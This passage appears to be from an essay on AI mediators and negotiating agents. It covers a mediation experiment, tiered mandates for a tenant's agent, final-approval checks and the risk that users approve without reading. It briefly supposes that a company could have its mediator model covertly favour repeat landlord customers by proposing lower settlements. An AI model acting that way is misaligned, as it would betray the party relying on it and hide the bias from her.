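These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI did calm the sellers somewhat. Their average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after its messages, while the human mediators produced no significant drop. Another model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear.

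The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, and the human mediators at 7% of theirs. For example, the AI might propose that the buyer apologise and the seller remove a review and give 20% store credit. The human mediators typically just told both sides that they would have to compromise. When the parties' priorities allowed trades, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

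Both kinds of mediator could see how the parties had ranked the issues, so they didn't have to do the difficult work of discovering those priorities. When the sellers ranked the issues again afterwards, their new rankings correlated only moderately with the original ones (0.58), so a mediator that relied on the original ranking could pursue something the seller no longer wanted most.

In one dispute handled by a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer was willing to return it. They then argued about who should apologise, and the talks collapsed. The tenant and her landlord could also nearly agree on the money and still fail to settle, if she wants an admission and he won't give one.

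Other online procedures deal only with the amount. *Online Dispute Resolution*, a registered experiment, has people divide 100 points, either by bargaining directly or through a procedure based on sealed bids. It is designed to test whether people benefit from revising their bids after an impasse, or from having an algorithm intervene when their requests are incompatible. A procedure like this could help the tenant and landlord agree on a figure between $1,500 and $2,000, but the reference would not come up because the bids contain only amounts.

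### Who owns the go-between

A neutral model learns more about both sides than either would tell the other, and the company that runs it may have a reason to favor one of them. Suppose the company offers the service to landlords, and this landlord has 200 flats. He may bring it dozens of disputes, while the tenant will probably bring one. The company could keep his business by having its model propose $1,310 instead of $1,640. She would still be $10 better off than with her first settlement, so she might well accept, and she couldn't tell from the proposal that the landlord had gained $670.

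Yang and Nyarko call their model an "information fiduciary", a term for someone with a duty not to use confidential information against the person who gave it. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can meet such a duty. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that loyalty to users conflicts with a company's duty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that the law often governs people who owe duties to more than one party. Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection has less force for a service that handles a single deal between two people and doesn't make money from their information. Their experiment fits that description, but a company with landlords as regular customers would fit it less well.

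A public body might be a better owner. Jason Ward argues in CBA National's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026) that Canadian courts should host AI mediation for family disputes, and that they lack little except the will to do it. A court doesn't depend on landlords for income, but it may prefer any settlement to none because it wants to clear its backlog. Whoever runs the service could publish its rule for dividing gains and let auditors check past proposals against it. The tenant's own agent could also examine each proposal solely in her interest, which a go-between serving both sides can't do.

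### A mandate in tiers

Before the talks begin, the tenant can also tell her agent which offers it may accept alone, which it must bring to her, and which it must refuse. She can likewise specify what information it may share freely, what it must ask her about first, and what it must withhold.

| | Offers | Information for the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent may act alone** | $2,000 within 30 days | Photographs of the clean flat; that she would like a reference |
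| **Agent must ask her** | $2,000 later than that; at least $1,500 with early payment, a reference or another new term | That her next landlord requires a reference |
| **Agent must refuse** | Less than $1,500; any deal that says she damaged the flat | Her overdraft; the least she would accept |

Under this mandate, the agent no longer has to decide whether a three-month delay counts as success, and it can pursue the reference without authority to pay for it. The landlord's offer of $1,500 this week with a reference falls in the middle row, so the agent reports it to the user, and she decides.

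However, she has to write the rules before she knows what the landlord will offer. If she needs both cash and a reference, $1,400 this week with a letter is worth $2,100 to her, but the agent has to refuse it because the cash is below $1,500. She could avoid this by keeping the bottom row for things she would reject at any price, such as a false admission of damage, and having the agent report unusual packages below $1,500. The agent would then have to screen out offers that are merely lower, or the landlord could wear her down with questions. She also needs an easy way to change the figures, since she may learn things during the talks that change what she wants.

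Final approval adds a second check. In one of the $100 games run by Pan and colleagues, a simulated user had told its agent to give up $43 if the other side held firm. The other side did, and the agent accepted. The agent then had to ask the user to approve the exact deal. The software attached the terms, so the agent did not retype them. The user approved because it had already authorised the figure and the remaining $57 was better than nothing.

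That approval was redundant in this case, but it helps when the agent has misread the offer or its instructions. If a mistake would cost the tenant $500 and she values the trouble of checking at $20, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. She could reasonably skip the check for a deal that plainly meets her demand, such as $2,000 tomorrow.

### An offer that lasts an hour

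Suppose the landlord offers $1,500 this week with a reference and gives the agent an hour to answer. The landlord also remains willing to pay $2,000 in three months. The tenant is in a meeting and sees nothing until the hour is up. The table shows what she ends up with.

| Arrangement | If she needs cash and a reference | If she needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, or a mandate that says to ask her | $2,000 | $2,000 |
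| Delegate with a veto window | $2,200 | $1,500 |
| Settle for $2,000, and he later agrees to the other deal | $2,200 | $2,000 |
| Settle for $2,000, and he later refuses to change it | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Settling first does at least as well as the others in every case except the last, where a delegate would have accepted an offer before it disappeared. But it works only if the landlord is willing to meet her demand. If $1,500 is the only offer he will make, the agent has no safe agreement to improve on, and accepting the $1,500 in the hope of a better revision would give up the money she told it to recover. The second round also takes time, and a revision that arrives after her next landlord has chosen another tenant is worth $400 less to her.

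The first agreement protects her only if the landlord keeps it. He has promised to pay in three months, and a proposal for quick payment at a discount suggests to him that she is short of money, even if the go-between never mentions her overdraft. He could then pay late and count on her being unable to wait for a court. She would be safer if he first put the money with a deposit scheme or another third party.

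### Approval without reading

Every arrangement that leaves the final decision with the tenant assumes that she thinks about that decision. In the chip game, players who asked the adviser for a proposal submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. Many may have read it and agreed, but they had less than a minute for each turn, so some probably didn't. The professional analysts who worked with Anthropic's programming agent accepted its preferred option even more often, although the researchers had picked that option at random.

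Final approval is less valuable when the user approves requests carelessly. If the tenant reads only one request in four, she catches a quarter of the mistakes. Approval still causes her $20 of trouble, so it is worth having only when the chance of a mistake is above 16%. A tiered mandate helps by sending her fewer requests that are more likely to deserve her attention.

The wording of a request also matters, because "Approve settlement?" makes it easy to say yes quickly. It would be better for the agent to quote the landlord's offer next to the $2,000 she asked for, and state that accepting means giving up the other $500 for good. She may still approve it in a few seconds, but she will have seen what she loses by accepting.
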